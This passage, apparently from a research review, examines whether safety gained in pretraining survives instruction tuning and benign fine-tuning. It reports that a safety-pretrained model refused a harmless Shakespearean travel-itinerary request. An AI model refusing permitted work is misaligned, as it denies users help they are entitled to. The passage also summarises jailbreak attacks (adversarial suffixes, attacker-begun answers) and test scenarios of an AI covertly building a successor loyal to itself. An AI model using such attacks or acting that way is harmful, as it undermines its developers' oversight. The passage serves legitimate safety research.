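The last step was benign fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table gives attack success rates in percent. A dash marks a stage for which Maini and colleagues report no figure.

| Pretraining data and decoding | Base model | After instruction tuning | After GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard web data | 44.1 | 1.6 | 38.8 |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | – | – | 43.8 |
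| Rewritten pages added | – | – | 33.6 |
| Refusal dialogues added as well | – | – | 25.1 |
| Moral education added as well | – | – | 20.0 |
| Full recipe, ordinary decoding | 28.8 | 0.7 | 23.0 |
| Full recipe, SafeBeam | 11.6 | 0.0 | 8.3 |

(The paper's abstract puts the final figure at 8.4% and its introduction at 8.3%.)

The standard model and the full recipe with SafeBeam were 1.6 points apart after instruction tuning and about 30 points apart after fine-tuning on GSM8K. GSM8K contains math problems and nothing about safety, so neither model can have learned from it to treat harmful requests differently.

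SafeBeam accounts for roughly half of those 30 points, though. The standard model never learned the warning token and so can't use SafeBeam, which makes the 30-point gap a comparison between complete systems. With ordinary decoding for both models, the effect of the pretraining data is smaller:

| Gap to the standard model, in points | Base | After instruction tuning | After GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
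| Full recipe, ordinary decoding | 15.3 | 0.9 (6% survives) | 15.8 (103%) |
| Full recipe, SafeBeam | 32.5 | 1.6 (5% survives) | 30.5 (94%) |

The surviving fractions are rough because the base models completed passages while the assistants answered requests. That mismatch doesn't affect the comparison between the last two columns, which use the same four lists of harmful requests.

Measured in log-odds with ordinary decoding, the gap is 0.67 between the base models, 0.84 after instruction tuning and 0.75 after GSM8K, so on this scale instruction tuning did not shrink it. But the 0.84 is very uncertain. The four lists together contain about 1,000 requests, judging by the step size of the rates in later papers, so the rates of 1.6% and 0.7% after instruction tuning correspond to around 16 and 7 harmful answers. That gives the 0.84 a margin of error of about 0.9, which means the gap could have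 vanished or doubled. Only the measurement after GSM8K is usable.

### A dispute about wording

Maini and colleagues described the standard model as "nearly quadrupling" its attack success rate after benign fine-tuning, and safety-pretrained models as showing "only a marginal increase". Readers objected to both phrases. The standard model's rate rose from 1.6% to 38.8%, a factor of 24. The rate for the safety-pretrained model with the full recipe and ordinary decoding rose from 0.7% to 23.0%, a factor of 33, so it deteriorated more in relative terms.

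"Marginal" could refer to percentage points. The rates rose by 37.2 points in the standard model, 22.3 in the full recipe with ordinary decoding and 8.3 with SafeBeam. Even on this reading, "marginal" is generous for a rise of 8.3 points and wrong for one of 22.3. "Quadrupling" fits neither reading, and may come from a comparison between models, since the standard model's final rate was between four and five times that of the SafeBeam model.

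The critics mainly objected that all the models returned most of the way to where they began. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, the standard model was back at 88% of its base rate, the full recipe at 80%, and the full recipe with SafeBeam at 72%. The safety-pretrained model ended lower mostly because it had started lower, and only slightly because its safety tuning held better. This is a fair criticism of a claim about robustness, but it is also the paper's most informative result about what survives post-training. Instruction tuning hid the difference between the two base models but left it largely intact, as reversion theory would predict.

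### When the safer data starts

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, a 2026 study by some of the same researchers, used the same data and model size to test when safer data works best. The study trained four models on 600 billion tokens each, using only pages with a score of 0 until the rewritten pages, refusals and other interventions were added. Three models received these interventions after 0%, 20% or 60% of the tokens, and the fourth never did. All four then went through the same instruction tuning and benign fine-tuning.

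The best starting point depended on how the model produced its answers.

| Test | Safest start with ordinary decoding | Safest start with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After GSM8K | About 20% | 0% |
| Adversarial suffixes | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

SafeBeam needs good estimates of when the warning token would appear, and a model that sees the token from the beginning has more practice. In support of this, the researchers found that a simple linear classifier trained on final-layer activations was best at telling safe text from harmful text when the model had seen tagged text from the start. For ordinary decoding, they hypothesise that a model may learn safe behaviour more deeply once it has a stable grasp of language.

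The differences between starting points were clearest after fine-tuning on GSM8K. So the effects of the data's timing, like those of its content, can be easier to see after benign fine-tuning than right after instruction tuning.

But starting the interventions earlier also means more safety data. The model that started at 0% of training had them for all 600 billion tokens, while the one that started at 60% had them for only 240 billion. The researchers acknowledge this and reply that the safest model wasn't always the one with the most safety data. That could also happen if a moderate amount of safety data works best. Their earlier study found a similar pattern with the warning token, which worked better at 5% of positions than at 3% or 10%. Separating timing from amount would require models that start at different times but receive the same total. Later studies disagree about whether early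 or late placement is better.

The error bands are also too narrow for this purpose. They appear to reflect five rounds of sampling from each trained model, so they leave out variation between pretraining runs. No model in the study was trained on ordinary web data, so the study does not measure a safety gap in the sense used here.

### When cleaner data leaves a less safe model

The model that never received the interventions had the cleanest data of the four, and with ordinary decoding it was the least safe base model. Maini and colleagues had seen a similar pattern after fine-tuning on GSM8K. The model trained only on pages with a score of 0 complied with 43.8% of harmful requests, against 38.8% for the standard model. They concluded that a model without exposure to harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it. The 5-point difference is small, since with about 1,000 requests sampling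 error alone is around 4 points either way, and each figure comes from a single pretraining run.

Kenneth Li, Yida Chen and colleagues offered an explanation in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025). They trained models of about 1 billion parameters on mixtures with different shares of toxic text. More toxic text made the base model more toxic but also made the toxicity easier to remove afterwards.

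Their explanation is based on how a model stores concepts. A concept often corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, the numbers a language model computes as it reads. A model has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so these directions overlap. If toxic text is rare in training, the direction for toxicity will tend to overlap heavily with those for other concepts, and pushing the model away from it damages those concepts too. With more toxic examples, the model develops a more separate direction for toxicity, which a developer can suppress more strongly with less damage to other concepts.

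Post-training can therefore reverse which of two models is safer. Suppose a standard base model gives toxic answers to 30% of prompts and a filtered one to 20%. After equally strong detoxification, the standard model falls to 2% and the filtered one to 4%. The filtered model's advantage has gone from 10 points to −2, so the surviving fraction is −20%. A fraction near zero can arise partly because post-training erased an advantage and partly because it worked better on the model with the worse data. Touvron and colleagues had described the second effect in Llama 2, where models with less filtering needed fewer safety examples.

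This mechanism might depend on model size. A larger model has more dimensions and should need fewer toxic examples to represent toxicity along its own direction. If so, leaving toxic text in the pretraining data would help larger models less, and the advantage of filtering would survive post-training better in larger models, contrary to the hypothesis. This prediction is speculative, and results from one model size can't test it.

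The reversal also applies much more to filtering than to Maini and colleagues' full recipe. Their best models were trained on plenty of harmful subject matter, with either explanations around it or warning tokens inside it. Each added kind of text lowered attack success after fine-tuning on GSM8K, from 43.8% to 20.0% in three steps (see the earlier table).

### Safety judgements inside the pretraining text

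Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Safe Data* that even perfectly clean data would not prevent harmful answers, because a model can combine harmless facts into them. They tested this in an invented medical world, with models of 135 million parameters. They classed a statement such as "drug B leads to heart failure" as harmless, since a patient may need to know it, but classed an answer to a question about how to cause heart failure in someone as harmful. When they removed every harmful statement from pretraining, an attacker who supplied the beginning of an answer still got a harmful one 30.6% of the time. Removing every mention of a bad outcome brought this close to zero, but accuracy on harmless questions fell from 73% to 54%.

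Their alternative adds safety labels to the text without changing its wording. A small classifier reads each document in segments of up to 100 words and inserts a label after each one, either "safe" or "unsafe" with a category. The text ends after an unsafe label. The model learns to predict the labels as well as the text, so it can label what it has just written and stop if it is unsafe. Instruction tuning can include the same labels in its example answers.

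The main models had 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens. Li and colleagues kept instruction tuning fairly light so that it would not obscure the effects of pretraining. Before tuning, the standard base model completed 9.9% of harmful passages, and the base model with verdicts completed 2.9%. After tuning, the standard model, the model with verdicts at both stages and SafeLM all refused nearly every plainly worded harmful request.

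They attacked the models to look for a difference below that floor. In one attack, they supplied the first 20 characters of a harmful answer and let the model continue. In the others, they added adversarial suffixes to requests from two lists, DirectHarm4 and AdvBench. They tested each of the two kinds of pretraining with each of two kinds of tuning, which makes this the cleanest test of post-training in the group. The figures are the percentage of answers that complied with the harmful request.

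| Verdicts in pretraining | Verdicts in tuning | Answer begun by attacker | Suffixes, DirectHarm4 | Suffixes, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 64.2 | 21.2 | 35.7 |
| Yes | No | 65.5 | 22.4 | 60.2 |
| No | Yes | 17.7 | 4.9 | 7.4 |
| Yes | Yes | 7.5 | 2.9 | 1.6 |

After ordinary instruction tuning, safety pretraining gave no protection against any of the attacks, and the safety-pretrained model did much worse on AdvBench. When the tuning data included verdicts, the safety-pretrained model did better on all three. When the attacker began the answer, its advantage was 10 points, or about 1 unit of log-odds, so the result does not depend on the choice of scale.

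Models with the same pretraining can therefore keep or lose their safety advantage, depending on whether post-training continues the behaviour that pretraining taught. Li and colleagues attribute the loss to the large difference between ordinary pretraining text and tuning data. This complicates comparisons of model sizes across developers, because a company that tunes its large model in a different format could lose a safety difference that would have survived in its small one.

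They also repeated the experiment at 135 million, 360 million, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters. At each size, they compared a model with verdicts in both pretraining and tuning against one with verdicts only in tuning. Both models had the same kind of post-training, so the difference between them measures what pretraining still contributed. The models with verdicts in both stages resisted attack better at all four sizes.

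A second test points partly the other way. Li and colleagues measured how well the models told safe text from unsafe. At 1.7 billion parameters, the model with verdicts in both stages identified 91% of unsafe responses, and the one with verdicts only in tuning identified 80%. The tuning-only models improved rapidly with size but never caught up. The researchers suggest that larger models learn more from the limited examples in post-training, which is close to the reasoning behind the hypothesis.

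This is some evidence about the effect of size, but it is weak. Gaps between recognition scores shrink in percentage points near 100%, just as gaps between harm rates shrink near zero, because there is little room left for a difference. The comparison also lacks harm rates for the base models at each size, so the fraction of the safety difference that survived post-training is unknown. Li and colleagues measured only whether one trained habit survived post-training that deliberately reinforced it. Ordinary post-training had already removed the benefit at 1.7 billion parameters, so a larger model could not have shown more complete erasure.

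Further training also weakened the habit. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, the attack success rate was 20.75%. It was zero when a provider controlled the fine-tuning, mixed in about 30 of the original tuning examples and prompted the model to begin with a verdict.

### Copying SafeLM's behaviour into other models

*Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) first compared SafeLM with SmolLM2-1.7B, the public model with the same architecture. After the same safety post-training, SafeLM complied with an average of 0.16% of harmful requests across four benchmarks, and SmolLM2 with 2.58%. After one epoch of fine-tuning on GSM8K, the averages rose to 0.80% and 14.16%, which widened the gap from about 2 percentage points to about 13.

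This result may not independently confirm the gap that Maini and colleagues found, because the models differ in more than safety data. SmolLM2 scored 49.6% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while the standard model that Maini and colleagues trained for their own comparison scored only 27.4%, about the same as SafeLM. SmolLM2's pretraining was evidently much more effective, and a weak model may fail to help with harmful requests because it fails to help with most requests. Li and colleagues found that SafeLM followed detailed instructions about half as often as their own standard model. SafeLM also refused to write a travel itinerary for Japan in Shakespearean style, and its response described the request as culturally inappropriate.

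The measured effect of benign fine-tuning also depends heavily on the setup. The released SafeLM rose to only 0.80% here, while Maini and colleagues had reported 23.0% for their full recipe with ordinary decoding. In the later paper, models always generated the most likely next token, whereas in the earlier work they sampled from the ten most likely. The fine-tuning settings may also have differed.

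SafeLM also complied with far fewer harmful requests than the standard model when some of the fine-tuning data was harmful. On a separate test, it complied with 23.2% of harmful requests when unsafe answers made up 20% of the data, and with 40.8% when they made up 40%. But when Li and colleagues trained SafeLM on harmful examples with only a very small number of its own tuning examples mixed in, its attack success rate rose above 75%.

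The main experiment in *Can Native Safety Travel?* tried to give standard models the same resilience through distillation, in which one model (the student) learns to match the predictions of another (the teacher). The student writes an answer, and at each token the method compares its probabilities with the teacher's. The student then trains to reduce

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) × log(p(v) / q(v))

where p(v) and q(v) are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to token v. The sum runs over the student's 16 most likely tokens. This term gets a weight of 0.7, and ordinary instruction tuning gets the remaining 0.3.

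With SafeLM's base model as the teacher and SmolLM2 as the student, attack success rose from 0.16% to 5.16% after training on GSM8K, compared with a rise from 2.58% to 14.16% under ordinary safety tuning. In one control run, the teacher was a standard model with safety tuning, and attack success rose from 1.78% to 15.82%. In another, the student learned from answers SafeLM had written instead of its own, and attack success rose from 0.31% to 15.47%. All these students looked safe before GSM8K, but only the student whose own answers SafeLM corrected stayed reasonably safe afterwards.

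The paper then used SafeLM to teach two larger Llama models. Their tokenizers divide text differently from SafeLM's, so for these models the method matched stretches of text instead of single tokens.

| Student | Ordinary safety tuning, before and after GSM8K | Distillation from SafeLM, before and after GSM8K | Gap after GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2, 1.7 billion | 2.58% → 14.16% | 0.16% → 5.16% | 9.0 points |
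| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 0.55% → 18.74% | 1.70% → 11.57% | 7.2 points |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 0.47% → 16.66% | 0.44% → 11.86% | 4.8 points |

The benefit is smaller for larger students, in both percentage points and log-odds. This doesn't show that erasure increases with size, because the step from 1.7 to 3 billion parameters also changes the model family and the distillation method, and the teacher stays at 1.7 billion throughout. The students also had standard pretraining, so their safety advantage came from a form of post-training.

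The figure for the largest model, the 8-billion-parameter student, is also weaker than it looks because it comes mostly from one benchmark. TDC appears to have only 50 requests, but it counts as much as each of the other three benchmarks in the average. On TDC, the student complied with 10% of requests after distillation and 28% after ordinary safety tuning. That difference of nine answers accounts for 4.5 points of the 4.8-point difference between the averages. On JailbreakBench, the distilled student did slightly worse than the one given ordinary safety tuning. *Can Native Safety Travel?* also used only one teacher, because safety-pretrained models are so scarce.

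## 2025: whether larger models trained on different data behave alike

Few safety-pretrained models exist, but in 2025 several groups compared dozens of ordinary models. Their results are the main support for the broader claim that capable post-trained models end up alike, whatever their pretraining data. If so, a large standard model and a large safety-pretrained one would probably behave alike too.

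The studies compared what models prefer, which mistakes they make and what they write. All of them found a lot of similarity, and two found that it increases with capability. It is much less clear whether post-training causes this similarity.

### Similar preferences

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 chat models to choose between pairs of events. The 500 events ranged from "You receive a kayak" to a 10% fall in global poverty. From each model's choices, they estimated a utility for every event, a number that is higher for events the model tends to choose. The estimate assumes that

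P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where μ is an event's average utility, σ² is its variance, and Φ (the cumulative normal distribution) turns the difference into a probability.

They then computed the cosine similarity between the models' lists of utilities, which is 1 if two lists are proportional and about 0 if they are unrelated. It rose substantially with the models' scores on MMLU, the broad test of knowledge. Utilities also varied less among models with neighbouring MMLU scores when those models were more capable.

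Mazeika and colleagues call this an effect of scale, but a newer model can outscore an older one with the same number of parameters, so the trend combines the effects of size, better data and longer training. Most of the open models were also versions of Llama or Qwen, and models from one family tend to share training data.

Part of the trend may come from noise. Smaller models more often answer "A" whatever A stands for. The researchers asked each question in both orders and averaged the results, which turns such answers into ties. A model that ties on many pairs has poorly determined utilities, and noise of this kind lowers any correlation:

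measured similarity ≈ true similarity × √(reliability of model 1 × reliability of model 2)

Reliability is the share of the variation in a model's measured utilities that is real rather than noise. Suppose the true similarity is 0.8 for every pair of models. If reliability is 0.5 in small models and 0.95 in large ones, the measured similarity will be 0.40 between small models and 0.76 between large ones, so models will appear to converge with size even though they don't. Mazeika and colleagues found that utilities stayed stable when they reworded the questions, but they report those checks for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which are both fairly capable.

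The paper attributes the convergence to overlap in the models' pretraining data. That would count against the idea that post-training erases differences. If large models agree because they have read the same web pages, a model pretrained on deliberately different pages should keep different preferences. The study included no base models, so it could not check this.

Two assistants with the same default preferences could still differ when a prompt gives them another role. When the researchers had a model play American politicians, the utilities it gave as Bernie Sanders correlated at 0.98 with those it gave as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but at only 0.13 with those it gave as Donald Trump.

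### Similar mistakes

Two accurate models agree often simply because both are right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for this with a measure for multiple-choice questions that they call CAPA:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that two models pick the same option if each draws its answer from its own probabilities. Chance agreement is how often two models of the same accuracy would agree if their mistakes were unrelated. Suppose two models each give the right answer an average probability of 50% on questions with ten options. They would agree by chance 0.5 × 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.5) / 9 ≈ 28% of the time. If they actually agree 40% of the time, κ is about 0.17.

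Goel and colleagues applied the measure to 130 models and two sets of hard questions, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. This trend held in all 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro, and the difficulty of the questions did not explain it.

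This study did include base models, and the trend was steeper among instruction-tuned models than among base models. Of these comparisons, this result comes closest to supporting the hypothesis, because it suggests that post-training increases similarity more among more capable models. Goel and colleagues suspect that developers use similar instruction data.

A small comparison of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters shows how large the change can be. It includes two Falcon3 models from the same developer, one a transformer (the usual architecture for language models) and the other based on the Mamba architecture.

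| Pair of models | κ, base versions | κ, instruction-tuned versions |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon3 transformer and Falcon3 Mamba | 0.062 | 0.111 |
| Falcon3 transformer and Llama 3.1 | 0.042 | 0.173 |
| Falcon3 transformer and Mistral | 0.024 | 0.158 |
| Falcon3 Mamba and Llama 3.1 | 0.017 | 0.067 |
| Falcon3 Mamba and Mistral | 0.011 | 0.058 |

Among the base models, the two from the same developer were the most alike. After instruction tuning, one of them, the Falcon3 transformer, was more similar to models from two other companies than to its developer's other model. Post-training seems to have outweighed whatever the two shared from pretraining.

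But κ also depends on how confident the models are. Two models might favour the same option on every four-option question and be right half the time. If each gives its favourite a probability of 40% and the other options 20%, κ is 0.04. If each gives its favourite 100%, κ is 1, although their top answers are the same. Instruction tuning that only made models more confident would therefore raise κ. Goel and colleagues showed that similarity still rises with capability when they count only each model's top answer, but their comparisons of base and instruction-tuned models rely on the probabilities. Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard way to compare two sets of probabilities, showed no clear trend with capability.

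The questions also test knowledge and reasoning, so two models can miss the same chemistry questions and still differ in how readily they help with fraud.

### Similar answers to open questions

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) compared free text, which is closer to ordinary use. They took 100 open-ended requests from real conversations with chatbots and collected 50 answers to each from 25 models. They used another model to convert every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured the cosine similarity between embeddings.

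The average similarity between answers from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.82 with one of Alibaba's Qwen models and 0.81 with GPT-4o, although three different companies built them. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two of the Qwen models wrote identical sentences. The 25 models were the strongest or largest of their families, so these figures do not show whether similarity grows with size.

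It is hard to know how high a similarity of 0.8 is. Randomly paired answers from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but most of those pairs answer different requests, and any two descriptions of a slim phone case will resemble each other more than either resembles a poem. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that much of the reported similarity comes from answering the same prompt, though some remains under a stricter comparison. They also found that changing the prompt reliably makes the answers more varied. They do not settle whether the effect is real. The most useful comparison would be the same measurement on answers from 25 people.

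### Where the similarity might come from

Even if all these similarities are real, post-training is only one possible cause. Different developers train on much of the same web text. Some of that text now comes from chatbots, and developers also deliberately train on other models' answers, so one model can come to resemble another during pretraining or after it. Developers' preference data probably favors similar answers too. Jiang and colleagues mention shared data and text written by other models as possible causes, but leave the question to future work.

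The base models may also have been similar to begin with. Fortier, Chen and West (2026) tested this idea in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* by following models through post-training. They used Jiang and colleagues' 100 requests and measured how similar each model's answers were to one another. They tested OLMo 3 at 7 and 32 billion parameters and Tulu 3 at 8 and 70 billion.

After SFT, the average similarity was already above 0.7 for most requests, and DPO and reinforcement learning raised it only a little. This pattern held at both sizes in both families, so a fourfold to ninefold increase in size had no obvious effect on when the answers became repetitive.

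To find out whether SFT had created the repetition, Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned a base model with 8 billion parameters on about 1,000 examples, including thirty metaphors, none about the topics they planned to test. The tuned model still favoured certain metaphors, most of which must have come from pretraining. In a further run, the researchers added a metaphor that compared time to a sandwich. The model did not adopt it and still compared time to a river in 48% of its answers. But adding a single example of a metaphor that the model already favoured raised that metaphor's share to between 48% and 92%, depending on the topic. Base models also had favourites of their own under some prompts, without any fine-tuning.

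These results suggest that light post-training mostly brings out what a base model already prefers. But training did teach the sandwich once the data repeated it five to seven times, and safety training repeats its lesson far more often. Fortier and colleagues also measured repetition within a single model. Two models can each become repetitive while settling on different answers, which would make them less alike.

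Other work from 2026 compares base and post-trained models on different measures, and the results show no single trend with size. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) found that base models predict human behaviour better than their post-trained versions across families and sizes. In Qwen, that difference has grown with each generation, which could reflect heavier post-training in newer models. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) found that instruction tuning improved mathematics scores less in larger models. It raised the score of a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters from 29.0% to 67.2% on a set of competition problems, counting a problem as solved if any of 20 attempts succeeded. Above 70 billion parameters, base models did about as well as tuned ones, but scores were near 100%, so this may be only a ceiling effect.

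### Known pretraining data, at two sizes

Separating the two stages takes models whose pretraining data is known and deliberately varied. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, trained such models from scratch, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters. All but one of the pretraining mixtures contained two general collections of mathematical text and code. To these they added different amounts of three sets of solved problems, each with a recognisable format:

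- TinyGSM, where every solution is a Python function with a fixed name
- OpenMathInstruct1, where code sits between special tags
- OpenMathInstruct2, where solutions are in ordinary prose

The researchers then applied reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that other studies used for benign fine-tuning. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earned 0, regardless of format. Because the formats are distinct, they could see which part of the pretraining data each answer came from.

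The 150-million-parameter model trained on all three datasets was writing almost nothing but Python functions before the end of its first pass through the problems. Its accuracy on a single attempt rose most during this shift. Its chance of getting at least one correct answer in 64 attempts fell slightly towards the end, which suggests that its answers had become less varied. Larger models also settled on one format, but it was often different from the smaller model's.

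| Solved problems in pretraining | Format after reinforcement learning, 150 million | Format after reinforcement learning, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| All three sets | Python function | Prose |
| TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct2 | Python function | Prose |
| TinyGSM and four copies of OpenMathInstruct1 | Python function | Tagged code |
| TinyGSM and eight copies of OpenMathInstruct1 | Tagged code | – |

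Before reinforcement learning, the larger model trained on all three sets used prose less often than any other format, and its Python functions were more accurate than its prose. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a larger model is better able to reach correct answers in prose, while a smaller one depends on simple, predictable code. A test on the small model would have wrongly predicted which format the larger model would favor after reinforcement learning.

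The last two rows are a counterexample to the claim that post-training makes models alike. After pretraining, both small models used similar formats, producing tagged code more often than Python functions (62% against 28% in the first model). The same reinforcement learning then moved them in opposite directions, so a difference from pretraining that was barely visible in the base models became almost total. The model that had been pretrained on more tagged code kept using it and became less accurate, even though its Python functions had started out more accurate.

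Skill differences survived as well. On MATH-500, a harder set of problems, the 1-billion-parameter model trained on TinyGSM alone solved 4.8% before reinforcement learning and 9.6% after. The model also trained on OpenMathInstruct2 went from 33.4% to 43.6%. The gap was 28.6 points before and 34.0 after, a surviving fraction of 119%, or 86% in log-odds. With 500 problems, the apparent growth in points is within the margin of error, but reinforcement learning did not come close to erasing the gap. This is unsurprising, because practice on school problems can't replace the harder examples that the first model never saw.

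Training settings also affect how completely one format replaces the others. Developers often add a penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point. When Zhao and colleagues made this penalty ten times as strong, the small model still gave some answers in prose and reached about the same accuracy. With expert iteration, a method that repeatedly fine-tunes the original base model on its own correct answers, the preference for one format was slight.

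For safety, the main limitation of these experiments is that any format could earn the full reward, so pretraining and model size strongly influenced which one became dominant. Safety training rewards refusals directly, so it should push a standard model and a safety-pretrained one towards the same answer. In 2026, researchers did see models with different midtraining converge under reinforcement learning. Pretraining differences seem more likely to survive in situations the reward does not cover, such as unusual attacks or long tasks with tools.

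It is unclear whether reinforcement learning erases pretraining differences more completely in larger models. Zhao and colleagues compared two small models, one about seven times larger than the other, and each converged on a single format. Their results give no reason to think the erasure was more complete in the larger model, but they show that the behaviour reinforcement learning selects can change with size.

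## Early 2026: a gap that survives post-training at 6.9 billion parameters

Tice and colleagues studied whether models behave worse when their pretraining text describes AI systems behaving badly, and better when it describes AI systems behaving well. This is a different kind of safety from refusing harmful requests. Most of the difference they created in pretraining remained after SFT and DPO. But they tested only one model size, and their post-training contained little about the behaviour they measured.

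### Four models and a two-choice test

Tice and colleagues trained four models of 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each, counting midtraining. The models differed in what they read about AI:

- the unfiltered model read ordinary web text, including whatever people had written about AI
- the filtered model read the same corpus with most of the text about AI removed
- the misalignment model read the unfiltered corpus plus about 5.5 billion tokens of invented documents in which an AI behaves badly
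- the alignment model read the unfiltered corpus plus the same amount of invented documents in which an AI behaves well

The keyword filter dropped any document with a term such as "Skynet", "OpenAI" or "large language models", and any document that combined a word for an intelligent machine with a negative word such as "manipulates". It removed 9.3% of the pretraining data, including many pages on science, software and government as well as stories about dangerous machines. The researchers replaced the removed text with repeats of what remained.

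Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the test's 4,174 questions, based on texts about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can either make it share the developers' goals or make it loyal to the AI itself while appearing to comply. The misalignment rate, used here as the harm rate, is the share of questions on which a model picks the bad action. The researchers averaged it over four prompt wordings and both orders of the answers.

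They based 2,671 of the questions on articles, essays and podcasts, and wrote about 2,800 invented documents of each kind to match each of these questions. The documents ranged from research papers to film plots, and in each one an AI faces a similar choice and gives its reasons. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents.

On the article questions, the base models' misalignment rates were 45% for the unfiltered model, 31% for the filtered one, 51% for the misalignment model and 9% for the alignment model. On the textbook questions, the rates were 40%, 22%, 40% and 6%, in the same order.

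Random guessing would score 50%. The unfiltered base model scored 45%, so it chose the good action only slightly more often than the bad one and is better described as undecided than as badly behaved. Training on the alignment documents gave the model a clear preference for the good action.

### How much of the gap survived

All four models then went through the same SFT and DPO. With a system prompt for a "helpful, honest, and harmless" assistant, the unfiltered model's rate on the article questions was 34% and the alignment model's was 9%.

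The base models were told only that they were an AI, so comparing those figures with the base rates mixes the effects of training and the prompt. The closest match after post-training is the system prompt "You are an AI assistant."

| Misalignment rate, article questions | Base model | Post-trained, "AI assistant" prompt | Post-trained, "helpful, honest, and harmless" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 41.0% | 33.5% |
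| Filtered | 30.9% | 31.4% | 27.7% |
| Misalignment | 50.8% | 26.8% | 20.9% |
| Alignment | 9.2% | 12.4% | 9.3% |

With matched prompts, post-training lowered the unfiltered model's rate by less than 4 percentage points. The request for good behaviour lowered it by another 7 or 8 points. For all the surviving fractions below, the prompts are matched and the unfiltered model is the standard model.

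| Model and questions | Gap between base models | Gap after post-training | Survives, in points | Survives, in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment, articles | 35.5 points | 28.6 points | 81% | 77% |
| Alignment, textbook | 33.7 points | 29.2 points | 87% | 76% |
| Filtered, articles | 13.8 points | 9.6 points | 70% | 71% |
| Filtered, textbook | 17.9 points | 13.1 points | 73% | 70% |

The choice between percentage points and log-odds makes little difference here, because none of these rates is very close to zero, and the choice of prompt matters more. Without a system prompt, 61% of the alignment model's advantage on the article questions survived post-training on both scales. With the "helpful, honest, and harmless" prompt, 68% survived in percentage points and 77% in log-odds.

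The 81% is also uncertain by roughly 15 points either way, judging by how much the rates varied between prompt formats. That range excludes variation between training runs, which Tice and colleagues could not measure because they trained each model once. Even so, post-training clearly left a large gap at this size.

### Post-training aimed at something else

The most likely reason is that post-training had little effect on the tested behaviour in any model. Its safety examples came from three public datasets, CoCoNot, WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak, which mostly train a model to refuse requests it should not fulfil, including disguised ones. These examples made up about 5% of the SFT conversations and 10% of the preference pairs. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that this data did not target the risks in their test, such as deceiving developers or seeking power.

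Maini and colleagues found that only about 6% of a safety gap was visible straight after instruction tuning at 1.7 billion parameters, compared with 81% for Tice and colleagues at 6.9 billion. Maini and colleagues tuned their models to refuse harmful requests and then measured refusals, while Tice and colleagues tuned theirs mostly on chat, mathematics, code and instruction-following, and then asked about loyalty to developers. The difference between the two percentages probably has more to do with tuning and measurement than with model size, so it doesn't show that larger models keep more of what they learned in pretraining.

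A second measurement on the same models supports that reading. Tice and colleagues gave them TRAIT, a multiple-choice personality test, and looked at Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. The base models differed on these traits, but most of the differences disappeared after post-training. So the same round of post-training, at a single model size, erased most of one difference and left most of another. Perhaps this is because ordinary assistant data contains thousands of examples of considerate answers to people but hardly any of an AI deciding whether to hide something from its developers.

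### Two results that run the wrong way

Post-training made the alignment model slightly worse. Its rate rose from 9.2% to 12.4% on the article questions and from 5.9% to 9.6% on the textbook questions. On the article questions, its gap with the unfiltered model shrank by 6.9 points, 3.2 of which came from the alignment model getting worse. Four billion tokens of unrelated training may have weakened what the model learned from the documents. Small differences in wording between the prompts for the base and post-trained models could also explain some of the increase.

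The misalignment model is harder to explain. It had the highest rate of the four before post-training and ended well below both the unfiltered and the filtered models. Its disadvantage of 6 points became an advantage of 14, which gives a surviving fraction of −233%. (A base gap of 6 points is too small to divide by safely, but the change of order is plain enough.)

Kenneth Li and colleagues' work on toxic text suggests one explanation, which is that a model may be easier to steer away from bad examples if it has seen many of them. The misalignment documents also discuss the good action and why the AI rejected it, so they may teach a model to tell good actions from bad ones, and post-training could then build on that distinction. But misalignment documents had the opposite effect when the researchers added them late in training, which counts against both explanations.

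Something odd may also have happened in this run. The misalignment model's rate fell sharply during the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, although the share of misalignment documents in its data had not changed. Tice and colleagues found no obvious mistake in the setup that would explain the drop. Another run with a different random seed would show whether the result is real, but they could not afford one at about $35,000 per model.

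### Documents added late

Tice and colleagues also trained versions with the invented documents added only towards the end of training. For some, midtraining included about 500 million tokens of these documents. For others, the same amount was added after midtraining, in an extra run of 1 billion tokens, with the other half repeated from midtraining. The table compares each model with the unfiltered one on the article questions, using the matched prompt.

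| Documents and timing | Base model | After post-training | Gap that survives, in points | Gap that survives, in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment, throughout | 9.2% | 12.4% | 81% | 77% |
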